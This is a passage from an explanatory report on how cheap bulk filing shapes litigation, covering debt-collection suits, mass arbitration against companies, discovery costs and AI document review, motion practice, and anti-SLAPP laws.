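AI could also help debtors. If chatbots led more people to answer lawsuits, the default rate might fall from 70 to 50 percent. If the company then dropped the contested cases, its threshold would rise from $619 to $867, assuming preparation costs $20 and there is no scoring. But a chatbot can't help someone who doesn't know about the lawsuit, and AI could also make it cheaper for the company to fight contested cases.

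### A few companies file most of the suits

Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *Assembly-Line Plaintiffs* measured how concentrated bulk filing had become by 2020, using data on the most frequent filers in a range of state courts from 2004 onward and a sample of 1,000 court dockets. In many court systems, ten private filers brought between a fifth and a third of all civil cases. Most of the people these companies sued did not appear in court, and the courts awarded the companies money with little scrutiny of their claims.

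*Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022), a response to the article, praises the research but points out that debt suits, defaults and defendants without lawyers have been common since the country's founding.

There is no complete national count of debt suits, but the Pew Charitable Trusts put the number at up to 4.7 million in 2022. Filings fell during the pandemic and then recovered unevenly. In 2024, Connecticut, North Dakota and Texas had about 20 percent more debt suits than in 2019, according to data from the consulting firm January Advisors cited by The Journalist's Resource. Minnesota had about the same number, and Indiana, Virginia and Wisconsin had fewer.

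Debt collection lawsuits continued to recover in 2025. They reached 198 percent of their 2019 total in St. Louis County, Missouri, and 168 percent in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*. Lawsuits in Alabama reached the state's highest level on record. Fewer than 4 percent of people facing debt suits had a lawyer.

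Much of the growth came from one debt buyer, LVNV Funding. In the four states with available data, it filed 23 percent of all debt suits in 2025, nearly five times as many suits as it filed in 2019. That increase accounts for about 18 percent of all debt suits filed in those states in 2025.

The largest filers' combined share of debt suits has also grown. The table shows the ten largest filers' share in each state, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. The ten companies may differ between the two years.

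| State | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| Virginia | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Wisconsin | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Minnesota | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Connecticut | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| North Dakota | 66.7% | 67.9% |

Massachusetts courts received 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, over 60 percent more than in 2023. Nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them, and 56 percent of cases ended in default, according to GBH News. The nine companies filed mostly in small claims court, which exists so that people can settle minor disputes without the cost and delay of ordinary litigation.

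### Whether AI explains the rise in debt suits

A 2025 report by the National Center for State Courts suggested that AI was partly responsible for the growth in debt claims. Its reason was the one Robinson gave Law360, that contract cases were rising and other civil cases were not. Contract cases include debt suits, evictions and foreclosures.

AI does not explain the timing of the rise in contract filings well. Filings rose 21 percent in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT's release that November. They rose 15 percent in 2023 and 11 percent in 2024, according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*. If AI were the main cause, growth should have sped up as the tools improved and spread.

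Suits by sellers and creditors in a dozen states and territories rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary data from NCSC. Most of these suits were probably over debts. The growth came after ChatGPT's release, but some of it is a recovery from the pandemic, because debt suits in several states were at a low point in 2022.

The comparison with other kinds of cases also does little to show whether AI or economic hardship caused the rise in debt filings. Hardship would lead more people to miss credit card payments and be sued for debt, but it would leave injury suits unchanged. This is the same pattern that Robinson found suspicious.

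There is plenty of evidence of hardship. American household debt passed $18.5 trillion in 2025, a record, although about $13 trillion of it was mortgages. Lenders and the government had ended their pandemic relief, and consumer advocates describe people charging groceries and car repairs to credit cards. Experts who spoke to GBH News cited the end of that relief, the lending practices of large creditors, and an aggressive push by debt buyers and banks to file more cases.

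Household debt alone can't explain LVNV's filings, however, because it has not grown fivefold since 2019. AI doesn't easily explain them either. In Massachusetts, LVNV's filings rose by more than 170 percent from 2023 to 2025, while those of its competitor Midland rose by a little over 70 percent. Both companies operated in the same economy and could buy similar software. The gap more likely arose because they bought different amounts of debt or made different decisions about when to sue.

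Engstrom told The New York Times that the marginal cost of suing, meaning the cost of one more case, has gone down. Older software for scoring and filing would also lower that cost, so his explanation is not limited to AI. Legal Newsline reported that a study by the legal analytics company Lex Machina counted more than 182,000 debt suits in two California counties in 2025, nearly 30 percent more than a year earlier. The study cited economic pressure as well as automation and AI.

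The best-supported explanation is that unpaid debts piled up after the pandemic and companies that could already sue cheaply bought them. AI may have lowered their costs further since 2023, but nobody has measured by how much. If cheaper processing is making small debts worth suing over, the typical amount claimed should fall after adjusting for inflation. Researchers could check this because court filings usually state the amount.

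### Mass arbitration against companies

Many companies require customers or workers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Their contracts usually also bar class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that states could not make companies accept class arbitration of small consumer claims. For several years afterward, plaintiffs' lawyers saw no practical way to bring such claims in large numbers, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024).

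Under the rules of the main arbitration providers, a company owed a substantial fee on every case filed against it. A law firm could recruit thousands of people online and file all their claims at once, and the company would owe millions of dollars before an arbitrator had considered any of the claims. Harris, Masha and Swinton note in *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration* that the pressure to settle grew with the number of claims, which gave lawyers a reason to care more about quantity than quality.

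DoorDash, the food delivery company, faced this tactic in 2019. Its contracts required couriers to arbitrate through the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which charged filing fees of $300 to the courier and $1,900 to the company for each demand. In August and September, one law firm filed 6,250 demands on behalf of couriers who said DoorDash should have treated them as employees. The couriers paid over $1.2 million in fees. DoorDash owed nearly $12 million and refused to pay, so the AAA closed the files.

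In *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, couriers asked a federal court in the Northern District of California to enforce DoorDash's own arbitration agreement. DoorDash wanted the judge to wait for a proposed class settlement in a separate case, even though its contracts had barred couriers from bringing class actions. In February 2020, Judge William Alsup ordered the company to begin arbitration with 5,010 of the couriers, writing, "This hypocrisy will not be blessed." DoorDash's share of the fees was about $9.5 million, according to Courthouse News.

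Uber faced an even larger bill. By the time it went public in 2019, more than 60,000 drivers had filed arbitration demands or said they would. Staffing Industry Analysts put the company's filing fees at up to $1,500 per demand, which could total about $90 million. Legal experts estimated that resolving all the demands would cost at least $600 million and take decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber gambled on driver arbitration and might have come up the loser* (2019).

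Uber instead disclosed a settlement with drivers that it expected to cost $146 million to $170 million, according to CNN (2019). If the settlement covered 60,000 people, the average cost was roughly $2,400 to $2,800 per person. For many drivers, an individual claim of that size would not have been worth a lawyer's time.

A later campaign against Uber had less to do with recovering lost money. In 2020, Uber Eats waived delivery fees on orders from Black-owned restaurants. The law firm Consovoy McCarthy then looked for customers who had paid a fee to order from other restaurants and filed more than 31,000 nearly identical claims of race discrimination, according to Public Citizen's *Forced arbitration backfires on Uber*. The AAA's fees were likely to exceed $91 million, or about $2,900 per claim.

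Uber sued the American Arbitration Association (AAA) to avoid paying filing fees and lost in the New York Appellate Division (*Uber Tech., Inc. v. American Arbitration Assn., Inc*, 2022). According to Carlton Fields' *$91M in AAA Filing Fees*, the court noted that Uber had made a "business decision" to rule out class claims.

#### How strong the claims were

The threat of fees can push a company to settle weak claims, as a nuisance suit does. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the business lobby the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calculated in *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023) that 5,000 consumer claims would cost a company over $13 million in immediate fees under the AAA's schedule at the time. The institute also said defense lawyers often found more than 30 percent of claims obviously groundless, according to the law firm Goodwin.

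That estimate comes from the lawyers who were fighting the claims. In the DoorDash case, the finding came from a judge, but on a narrower question. Alsup refused to order arbitration for 869 of the 5,879 couriers, about 15 percent, because their lawyers had not shown that those couriers had agreed to the contract. Their complaints about pay may still have been valid. Alsup also warned that the law firm would have to reimburse DoorDash if the firm had overstated its authority to represent people.

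### How arbitration providers changed their fees

In January 2024 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) revised its rules for groups of 25 or more similar claims. The claimants' lawyers must now affirm that the information in each claim is true to the best of their knowledge. A "process arbitrator" can remove claims that don't meet the filing requirements before the parties owe per-claim fees. For this first stage, the company pays a flat $8,125 and the claimants together pay $3,125, however many claimants there are. The company also pays the process arbitrator by the hour. The AAA's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) keeps these fees.

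If 10,000 claims continue past that stage, the company pays $1.375 million in case fees and at least $4.5 million to have arbitrators appointed. Goodwin's *Updated AAA Rules and Fees Could Change* (2024) compares this $5.875 million total with $15.375 million under the old schedule, a cut of about 62 percent. The same figures imply that the claimants' share rises from $775,000 to $1.275 million, unless the company has agreed to pay it.

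The company can still face a large bill if the claims are sound enough to survive the first review. Harris and colleagues estimate that taking 500 cases to a hearing could cost it more than $5 million, or over $10,000 per case, not counting its own lawyers' fees. Most of that would go to the arbitrators, at $300 an hour. But the parties can agree to arbitrate the claims in small batches, so the company would learn how the first 50 fared before paying for the rest.

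JAMS, another large provider, adopted similar rules in May 2024 for groups of 75 or more claims. It charges one filing fee of $7,500, of which claimants pay up to $2,500. It later charges a fee for each arbitrator appointment instead of each claim, which saves the company money when one arbitrator handles a group. These rules apply only if the parties have agreed to them, so Harris and colleagues advise companies that use JAMS to revise their contracts.

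Business groups wanted the AAA to go further. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Proposed AAA Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025) asked the AAA to stop charging per-case fees in mass arbitrations and to enforce agreements to handle claims in stages. Arbitration providers have a reason to listen, because companies choose which provider to name in their contracts.

AI could make mass arbitration cheaper to organize. A claimants' firm could use it to answer inquiries, check each client's purchase records and draft individual demands. That would be especially useful now that lawyers have to vouch for every claim. But the DoorDash and Uber campaigns began before ChatGPT, so bulk filing against companies didn't depend on generative AI either.

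### Ticketmaster's new terms and *Heckman v. Live Nation*

Some companies changed their contracts without waiting for the main arbitration providers to lower their fees. In 2021 Ticketmaster, which had merged with the concert promoter Live Nation, was asking a court to send ticket buyers' claims to individual arbitration. The companies foresaw that they could face a large number of arbitration claims if the court agreed, and they became the first subscribers to New Era ADR, an arbitration company founded a year earlier that offered clients protection from mass arbitration. Eleven days later, with the case still pending, Ticketmaster amended its website terms to require arbitration under New Era's rules.

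The new terms covered past purchases as well as future ones, and customers accepted them by continuing to use the site. Many had to use the site to reach tickets they had already bought.

New Era could group similar claims and assign them to one arbitrator, who would first decide three test cases. The claimants picked one, the company picked one, and the arbitrator determined how to choose the third. The rulings in those cases would then control the issues that the remaining claims had in common.

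If 1,000 ticket buyers filed claims, rulings in three confidential cases could bind the other 997 buyers, who had no chance to join those cases. Live Nation would take part in all three and have the full record, which the other buyers would have no right to see. Complaints could not exceed ten pages, and claimants had no right to discovery. Live Nation could appeal an order to change its practices, but buyers could not appeal a refusal to issue one.

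In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this agreement was unconscionable under California law and refused to enforce it. The judges objected both to how Ticketmaster had imposed the terms and to the terms themselves. They also held, as a separate ground, that federal arbitration law did not override California's ban on class action waivers in standard-form contracts covering large numbers of small consumer claims.

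The decision's reach is disputed. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era's mass arbitration rules* (2024), written from the defense side, argues that the decision depends on New Era's unusual rules and does not affect most companies' contracts. Much of the opinion does concern those rules, which the judges found badly drafted and inconsistent. A company that gave everyone in a batch notice and a chance to opt out might therefore fare better. The separate ruling on class action waivers is harder to limit to one provider.

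The Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal on October 6, 2025, without giving a reason. The customers can now pursue their proposed antitrust class action in court, according to Claims Journal's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025). Ticketmaster had meanwhile switched to another arbitration provider. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, said the change "doesn't fix the fundamental problem," according to TicketNews' *Supreme Court Rejects Live Nation Appeal, Forcing It to Face Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025).

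### Who can change the rules

Debt buyers and mass arbitration firms both gained by spreading the cost of one set of papers over thousands of cases, but they had very different opponents. A company facing 6,000 claims has millions of dollars at stake and can hire lawyers to handle them together, while 6,000 people facing debt suits have perhaps $1,000 each at stake and may never learn of one another. The company also has a reason to spend money on getting better rules for the next dispute, as in Galanter's account of repeat players.

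Companies can often write those rules themselves. DoorDash's lawyers contacted another arbitration provider, CPR, in May 2019 about the cost of mass claims. CPR sent them a draft of new rules in October, and the lawyers returned it with comments and recommendations. In November, DoorDash began asking couriers to accept arbitration under CPR before they could sign in for new work. When couriers challenged the switch in court, DoorDash said they could opt out.

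Courts can limit such changes, as *Heckman* shows, and so can legislatures. Under a California law that took effect in 2020, a company that doesn't pay its arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date loses its right to insist on arbitration. The law did not help the DoorDash couriers, because Alsup held that it did not apply to events before it took effect.

A person with an old credit card debt cannot amend the card agreement, choose a different court or set the interest on a judgment, so she depends on legislators to change the rules. In Massachusetts, supporters of a bill to reduce the 12 percent interest rate on judgments and protect more of debtors' wages have introduced a version every year since 2017 without success, according to GBH News. DoorDash, by contrast, had a new arbitration agreement about three months after the first couriers filed their demands.

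## Motions, discovery and suits meant to impose costs

Mass arbitration put pressure on companies because a claim cost much less to file than to answer. Ordinary lawsuits have the same imbalance. A lawyer can write a document request or a motion in an hour that takes the other side weeks to answer.

### Who pays for a document request

Suppose 50 tenants with moldy apartments sue their landlord, a company, for $8,000 each, or $400,000 in total. Their lawyer asks for all documents about mold, leaks or water damage since 2020. Writing the request takes an hour and costs $300. The company must find the documents, read them, and hold back anything privileged, such as letters to its lawyers.

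The company normally pays for all of that. The Supreme Court described this as a presumption in 1978, in a case mainly about who pays to notify the members of a class action. As *How We Got Here* (2018) points out, the Court also said that judges can shift the cost to the party that asked.

Cooter and Rubinfeld's *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (1994) showed why this arrangement leads to too many requests. A party keeps sending requests as long as the next one adds more to the value of its case than it costs to write. A request that raises the tenants' chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $400 to them, so their lawyer sends it even if the company must spend $15,000 to comply. Cooter and Rubinfeld call a request misuse if complying costs more than the asker can expect to gain, and abuse if the asker knows this.

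They use the term "impositional abuse" for requests meant only to run up the other side's bill. In their model, the parties split the savings from settling evenly, so every dollar of cost that the tenants can credibly threaten to impose raises the settlement by 50 cents. Threatening a request that would cost the company $15,000 to answer therefore adds $7,500 to the settlement, even if the company's files contain nothing useful. The company has to believe that the tenants would follow through, and a repeat player with a reputation for toughness is more easily believed. The company can make the same kind of threat by demanding years of messages from 50 phones.

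Cooter and Rubinfeld propose that each side pay the cost of answering the other's requests up to a set amount, and that the requesting side pay anything beyond it. Suppose the set amount is $1,500, the plaintiff's requests cost the defendant $2,000 to answer, and the defendant's requests cost the plaintiff $1,000. The plaintiff pays its own $1,000 and $500 of the defendant's bill, so each side pays $1,500. The plaintiff would also pay the full cost of answering any further requests it made. Courts would base the set amount on similar past cases so that the parties could not manipulate it.

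In *Back to the Future*, Redish and McNamara (2012) criticize the current rule for making the producing party fund part of its opponent's case, which they call a hidden subsidy. Judicature's *Discovery Cost Shifting* adds that the rule relies on judges, who usually know less about the case than the parties do, to decide whether a request is worth its cost.

One objection to cost shifting is that a landlord has most of the evidence and its tenants have little money. Cooter and Rubinfeld reply that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can advance the cost. That may be true for 50 tenants who together claim $400,000, but few lawyers would do it for one tenant with an $8,000 claim.

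Judges occasionally shift costs under the existing rules. In the District of Kansas's *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.* (2020), the judge repeatedly told the plaintiff to narrow his "scattershot" requests, then made him pay for a software-assisted review of about 322,000 documents. Because the plaintiff was the company's former chief executive, the decision is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who could not afford the bill.

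### What AI review does to the bill

Suppose the tenants' request covers 20,000 documents averaging three pages each. A lawyer who reads 40 documents an hour would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* gives only a rough idea of prices, because the survey had just 53 respondents, who reported what they believed the market prices to be. Among those who named a price per document, the most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00 for review by lawyers and $0.26 to $0.50 for review with generative AI. The example below assumes 75 cents per document for a lawyer and 30 cents for AI. It also assumes that the AI flags a quarter of the documents and that lawyers read those, plus a sample of 1,000 others.

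| | Lawyers read everything | AI reads first | AI reads first, larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Pages | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| First review | $15,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Lawyers' further reading | included | $4,500 | $8,250 |
| Total | $15,000 | $10,500 | $20,250 |

The AI costs 60 percent less per document, but the total cost falls by only 30 percent because lawyers still have work to do. If the tenants respond by requesting more documents, the saving is gone once their request covers about 29,000.

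AI also makes the request cheaper to write. If the tenants' lawyer can now write it in ten minutes, for $50, answering it costs 210 times as much as writing it, up from 50 times. The company is still better off, because the threat of the request now adds $5,250 to a settlement instead of $7,500. The danger for the company is a larger number of requests.

The newer *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) also found AI review cheaper. Of 23 respondents who priced both kinds of review, 18 put AI in a lower price band than lawyers working on site, and none put it in a higher one. Robinson discloses a second job as marketing chief of a company that sells such reviews. The price per document can leave out the cost of human checks and of documents the software fails to process. In the winter survey, about 40 percent of respondents did not know how their contracts handled those failures.

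Competition may have lowered prices further. A technology director at the law firm Finnegan describes a price war that began in October 2025, when Relativity, a large supplier of review software, announced that it would include unlimited AI review in one of its products. But Relativity's documentation describes an allowance with charges for exceeding it. The company declined to tell two researchers how large the allowance and the charges were.

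### From keyword search to generative AI

Lawyers once read paper files. When companies moved to email, lawyers began searching for keywords. A search for "mold" finds every message with that word, including those about cheese, but misses a janitor's note about black spots on a bedroom wall.

In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as responsive, meaning that the discovery request covers them, or not responsive. Software looks for patterns in those decisions and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be responsive. In a version called continuous active learning, it updates the ranking as the lawyers work through the list. Courts began to accept technology-assisted review in 2012, when Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge, issued the first judicial opinion approving it, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

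Generative AI doesn't need those training decisions. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as responsive, and the model applies the description to each document. Relativity's tool, aiR, returns a recommendation, a short explanation and the passages it relied on. The lawyer usually tests the instructions on a sample first, because a badly worded instruction can cause the same mistake thousands of times.

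### How accurate AI review is

Lawyers judge a review mainly by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are responsive.

The law firm Redgrave compared aiR with an older kind of software whose selections a team of contract lawyers then reviewed. The test used about 45,000 documents from litigation over opioid painkillers. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found that 73 were responsive. Keeling describes the results in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's blog.

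| | Generative AI | Older software and contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Lawyers' hours for the whole review | 18 | 1,123 |

The 18 hours exclude work that a real case might require. At these rates, the AI would have selected about 10,000 of the 45,000 documents, most of them not responsive. If lawyers read all 10,000 before handing them over, that would add 250 hours at 40 documents an hour.

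In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the data and concluded that the two methods performed about equally well. The contract lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so after they filtered any software's choices, its recall could not be much above 66 percent. Redgrave applied that filter only to the older software. When Cormack and Grossman applied it to both, recall was 64 percent for the older software and 59.5 percent for the AI. Without the filter, recall was 97 percent for the older software and 88 percent for the AI, though reaching 97 percent would probably cost too much.

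They also tested a cheaper form of the older technology, which they had helped to develop. Trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, it roughly matched the AI. At 40 documents an hour, the lawyers would need 50 hours to make those decisions. Most of the labor savings were therefore possible without generative AI.

The expert's judgment was not a perfect standard either. Keeling reports that the expert re-examined 151 documents that the AI had selected and the expert had rejected, this time with the AI's reasons, and changed 10 of the decisions. Both analyses rely on one set of documents from a famous series of lawsuits, and Redgrave has kept its instructions to the AI confidential. The analyses show that AI review can be about as good as ordinary review by contract lawyers, the standard courts already accept.

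### Whether cheaper review justifies larger requests

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, discovery must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

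AI review reduces the burden of answering discovery requests, which could make more of them proportional. Suppose the mold documents would raise the tenants' chance of winning by three percentage points, which is worth $12,000 to them. A judge who looked only at money would reject the request if it cost $15,000 to answer and allow it at $10,500. The company would then spend $10,500 on a request it could previously have refused. A judge can also weigh benefits the calculation leaves out, such as the health of people who still live in the building.

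Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that defends companies, complains that opponents and the government sometimes treat AI as if it had removed most of the burden of discovery. Some prosecutors insist that companies apply AI before they narrow the set of documents with search terms. The firm argues that companies use AI to cut the cost of discovery, not to widen its scope, and that collecting and storing data is still expensive.

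At the start of 2026, no court had declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive to a discovery request, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). In June, a federal magistrate judge in California considered a plan to use it for that purpose in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action by people who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service. LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to reduce its files to 204,444 documents and planned to let aiR, a generative AI tool, decide which of them were responsive, with people checking samples of its decisions.

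The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to skip the keyword searches and run the AI on the complete files of 19 employees. The judge refused because two of those employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of data and the plaintiffs had not shown that any search was inadequate. The order does not bind other courts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* stresses that it rests on the data volumes in this case. The article quotes no finding that cheaper AI can never justify a larger search.

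The judge also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error rates, because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what they received. Such a gap is hard for plaintiffs to identify. If, for example, the AI rejected 150,000 documents and 1 percent of them were responsive, the plaintiffs would be missing 1,500 documents, but only LinkedIn could measure that.

*Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls the case the first in which a federal court accepted generative AI for these final decisions. But the plaintiffs never challenged that part of the plan, so the judge did not have to decide whether the AI was accurate enough. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It accepted AI as an aid to human reviewers without requiring it, but doubted that the tools could handle a case that complex.

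### Reading what the other side hands over

A company can also overwhelm a weaker opponent with documents. AI should help, because one person can use it to search 20,000 pages. But companies often hand over sensitive files under a protective order, which restricts what the recipient may do with them.

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, a defendant without a lawyer kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own computer and let an AI program linked to his ChatGPT account read them. The protective order required him to certify safeguards before submitting confidential files to an AI tool, including that he could delete the files from the tool. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. In December 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

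The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case. He had broken a rule he had agreed to, but the rule was hard for him to follow because he could delete his own copies but couldn't guarantee that the AI provider's backups were deleted. A large law firm can negotiate a contract that covers those backups.

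eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools* (2026) describes another case, a class action in which the plaintiffs objected that a ban on putting confidential documents into open AI tools would raise their costs. The court rejected the objection because they had not tried to estimate the increase. Future plaintiffs could support the argument with price quotes.

### Motions

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case, limit discovery, exclude an expert or grant summary judgment. The plaintiff usually has two or three weeks to respond to each motion. In some courts, a judge can grant a motion simply because nobody opposed it.

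Suppose the landlord's lawyers have 120 hours for motions and each one takes 20 hours, so they can file six. If AI raised their productivity by 130 percent, as in the most favorable trial with law students, they could file almost 14. A tenant who needed ten hours to oppose each motion would work 138 hours instead of 60. If AI also halved the time she needed for each motion, she would work 69 hours, still nine more than before. The judge would have more than twice as many motions to decide, much as in the contest model.

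Court rules limit a party's ability to impose costs on its opponent by filing many motions. A defendant in federal court must generally combine its preliminary objections in one motion, and some courts limit the number of summary judgment motions. The rules for discovery disputes are looser, which gives a well-funded party more room to wear down its opponent.

There is little evidence that companies have begun to file more motions because of AI. Shah and Levy found more docket entries in cases where both sides had lawyers, but many of those entries may not be motions. Most companies also pay their lawyers by the hour, so they may prefer a smaller bill to extra motions. A better test would compare how many motions defendants with lawyers filed against people without lawyers before and after the defendants' law firms adopted AI.

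Artigliere and colleagues worry about a gap between opponents in competence with AI, as well as in the number of filings. A fluent but misleading summary of the evidence can influence a case even if every citation in it is real, and an opponent who doesn't understand the technology may not know what to check.

### Companies' complaints about AI-assisted opponents

Companies' lawyers make the opposite complaint, that people without lawyers now use AI to wear companies down. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White of Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, estimates that these cases cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file many motions and fight harder over discovery. That would add $6,000 to $9,000 to a defense that normally costs $60,000.

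Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, which defends companies against disability claims, described getting replies to court filings within an hour. A plaintiffs' lawyer would usually consider whether a motion was worth the time, but an aggrieved person with a chatbot may answer every filing, while the company pays a lawyer to read each reply and check its citations.

These are estimates by defense lawyers from a small number of cases, and White only suspects that most of the plaintiffs used AI. White also compares these cases with employment claims in general, most of which involve lawyers, so some of the extra cost could come from facing a plaintiff without one, as it did before ChatGPT. Comparing the cost of defending pro se suits in 2021 and 2026 would isolate the change better.

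The costs are well documented in at least one case. A man who claimed the rights to single-character internet addresses sued the company Verisign and the organization that oversees domain names, and repeatedly cited nonexistent cases. Arnold & Porter, a law firm for the defense, asked for more than $210,000 for checking the false citations and responding to bad-faith filings, and the judge awarded a little over $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief, most of it copied from earlier motions.

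### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Someone who files a SLAPP benefits from the defendant's legal costs even if he loses. Suppose a tenant posts photographs of her moldy bedroom online and the landlord sues her for defamation, demanding $100,000. If defending the case would cost her $30,000, she may delete the post even though everything in it is true. Other tenants may then decide not to post anything.

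No study has linked AI to a rise in SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe counted 1,049 between 2010 and 2023, but nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, and classifying a suit as a SLAPP requires judging the plaintiff's motives. A large company could already afford to sue its critics, so cheaper drafting changes little for it. AI could matter more for a small business or an angry individual whom a lawyer's fees would once have deterred. It could also help defendants, such as tenants, write their defenses.

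A subpoena, which demands documents or testimony from someone who may not be a party to the case, can have a similar effect. In federal cases, a lawyer can issue one without asking a judge. If the recipient objects in writing, the sender must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But the recipient may need a lawyer even to object, and a recipient who isn't a party has no discovery requests of its own to bargain with.

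In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it, NBC News reported. The company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home with a subpoena for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

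The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group then had trouble getting insurance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised legitimate questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

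Kwon's explanation fits the questions about funding, since coordination with Musk could have been relevant to the case. It fits the request for messages about a state bill less well. This doesn't show that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, but a small group has to bear the cost of responding whatever the motive. There is no public evidence that AI was used in these subpoenas, and a law firm could easily have written seven of them without it.

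### How anti-SLAPP laws work

Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end abusive cases before the defendant spends much money. California's law, enacted in 1992, has been a model for many others. The defendant files a special motion showing that the suit targets protected activity, such as speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning. Discovery normally stops while the motion is pending, and if it succeeds, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

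A $10,000 motion might replace a $30,000 defense for the tenant who posted the photographs. If she won, the landlord would have to pay most of her fees as well as its own, which reverses the usual incentive under the American rule, where each side pays its own lawyers. She would still have to find a lawyer willing to wait for payment, or write the motion herself.

Most states now have an anti-SLAPP law, but these laws vary in strength and there is no general federal one. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP procedures apply in federal court. In 2020 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused to apply California's. A plaintiff may therefore avoid a strong law by choosing where to sue. These laws generally apply to claims, so they offer less protection against a subpoena like the ones OpenAI sent.

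Anti-SLAPP motions can also be used to impose costs. In 2003 California's legislature found that defendants were abusing the state's anti-SLAPP law and exempted some public-interest suits and some claims over commercial speech from it. A company with AI-assisted lawyers could file these motions cheaply too.

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. People often call it Daphne's Law, after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who faced more than 40 lawsuits when she was murdered in 2017. Under the directive, courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim has enough substance to continue. Judges can also require the plaintiff to deposit money for the defendant's costs and penalize abusive suits.

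The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not apply when a landlord in Rome sues a tenant in Rome over a local dispute. It also excludes criminal defamation cases. Member states had to put the directive into national law by May 7, 2026, and Malta was the first to do so, in 2024. Member states can extend the same protection to domestic cases, as the European Commission has recommended since 2022.

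It is hard to measure whether anti-SLAPP laws deter abusive suits, because suits that are never filed leave no record. Counting successful motions doesn't settle the question, since a high number could mean that the law works well or that it has failed to discourage plaintiffs.

A dispute between Greenpeace and the pipeline company Energy Transfer is an early test of the directive. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organizations to pay the company more than $660 million over protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline, and the judge later cut the award by almost half. North Dakota has no anti-SLAPP law. Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, while Energy Transfer says it concerned unlawful conduct, not free speech. Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, has sued Energy Transfer in a Dutch court to recover its losses, relying partly on the directive's protection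 against abusive suits brought outside the EU.

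## What overload does to judges' decisions

Every motion that burdens an opponent also burdens the judge who has to decide it. An overloaded court can make people wait longer or give each case less attention. Court statistics record delays fairly well but hardly show how much attention each case gets.

### Why a few more cases can cause a long delay

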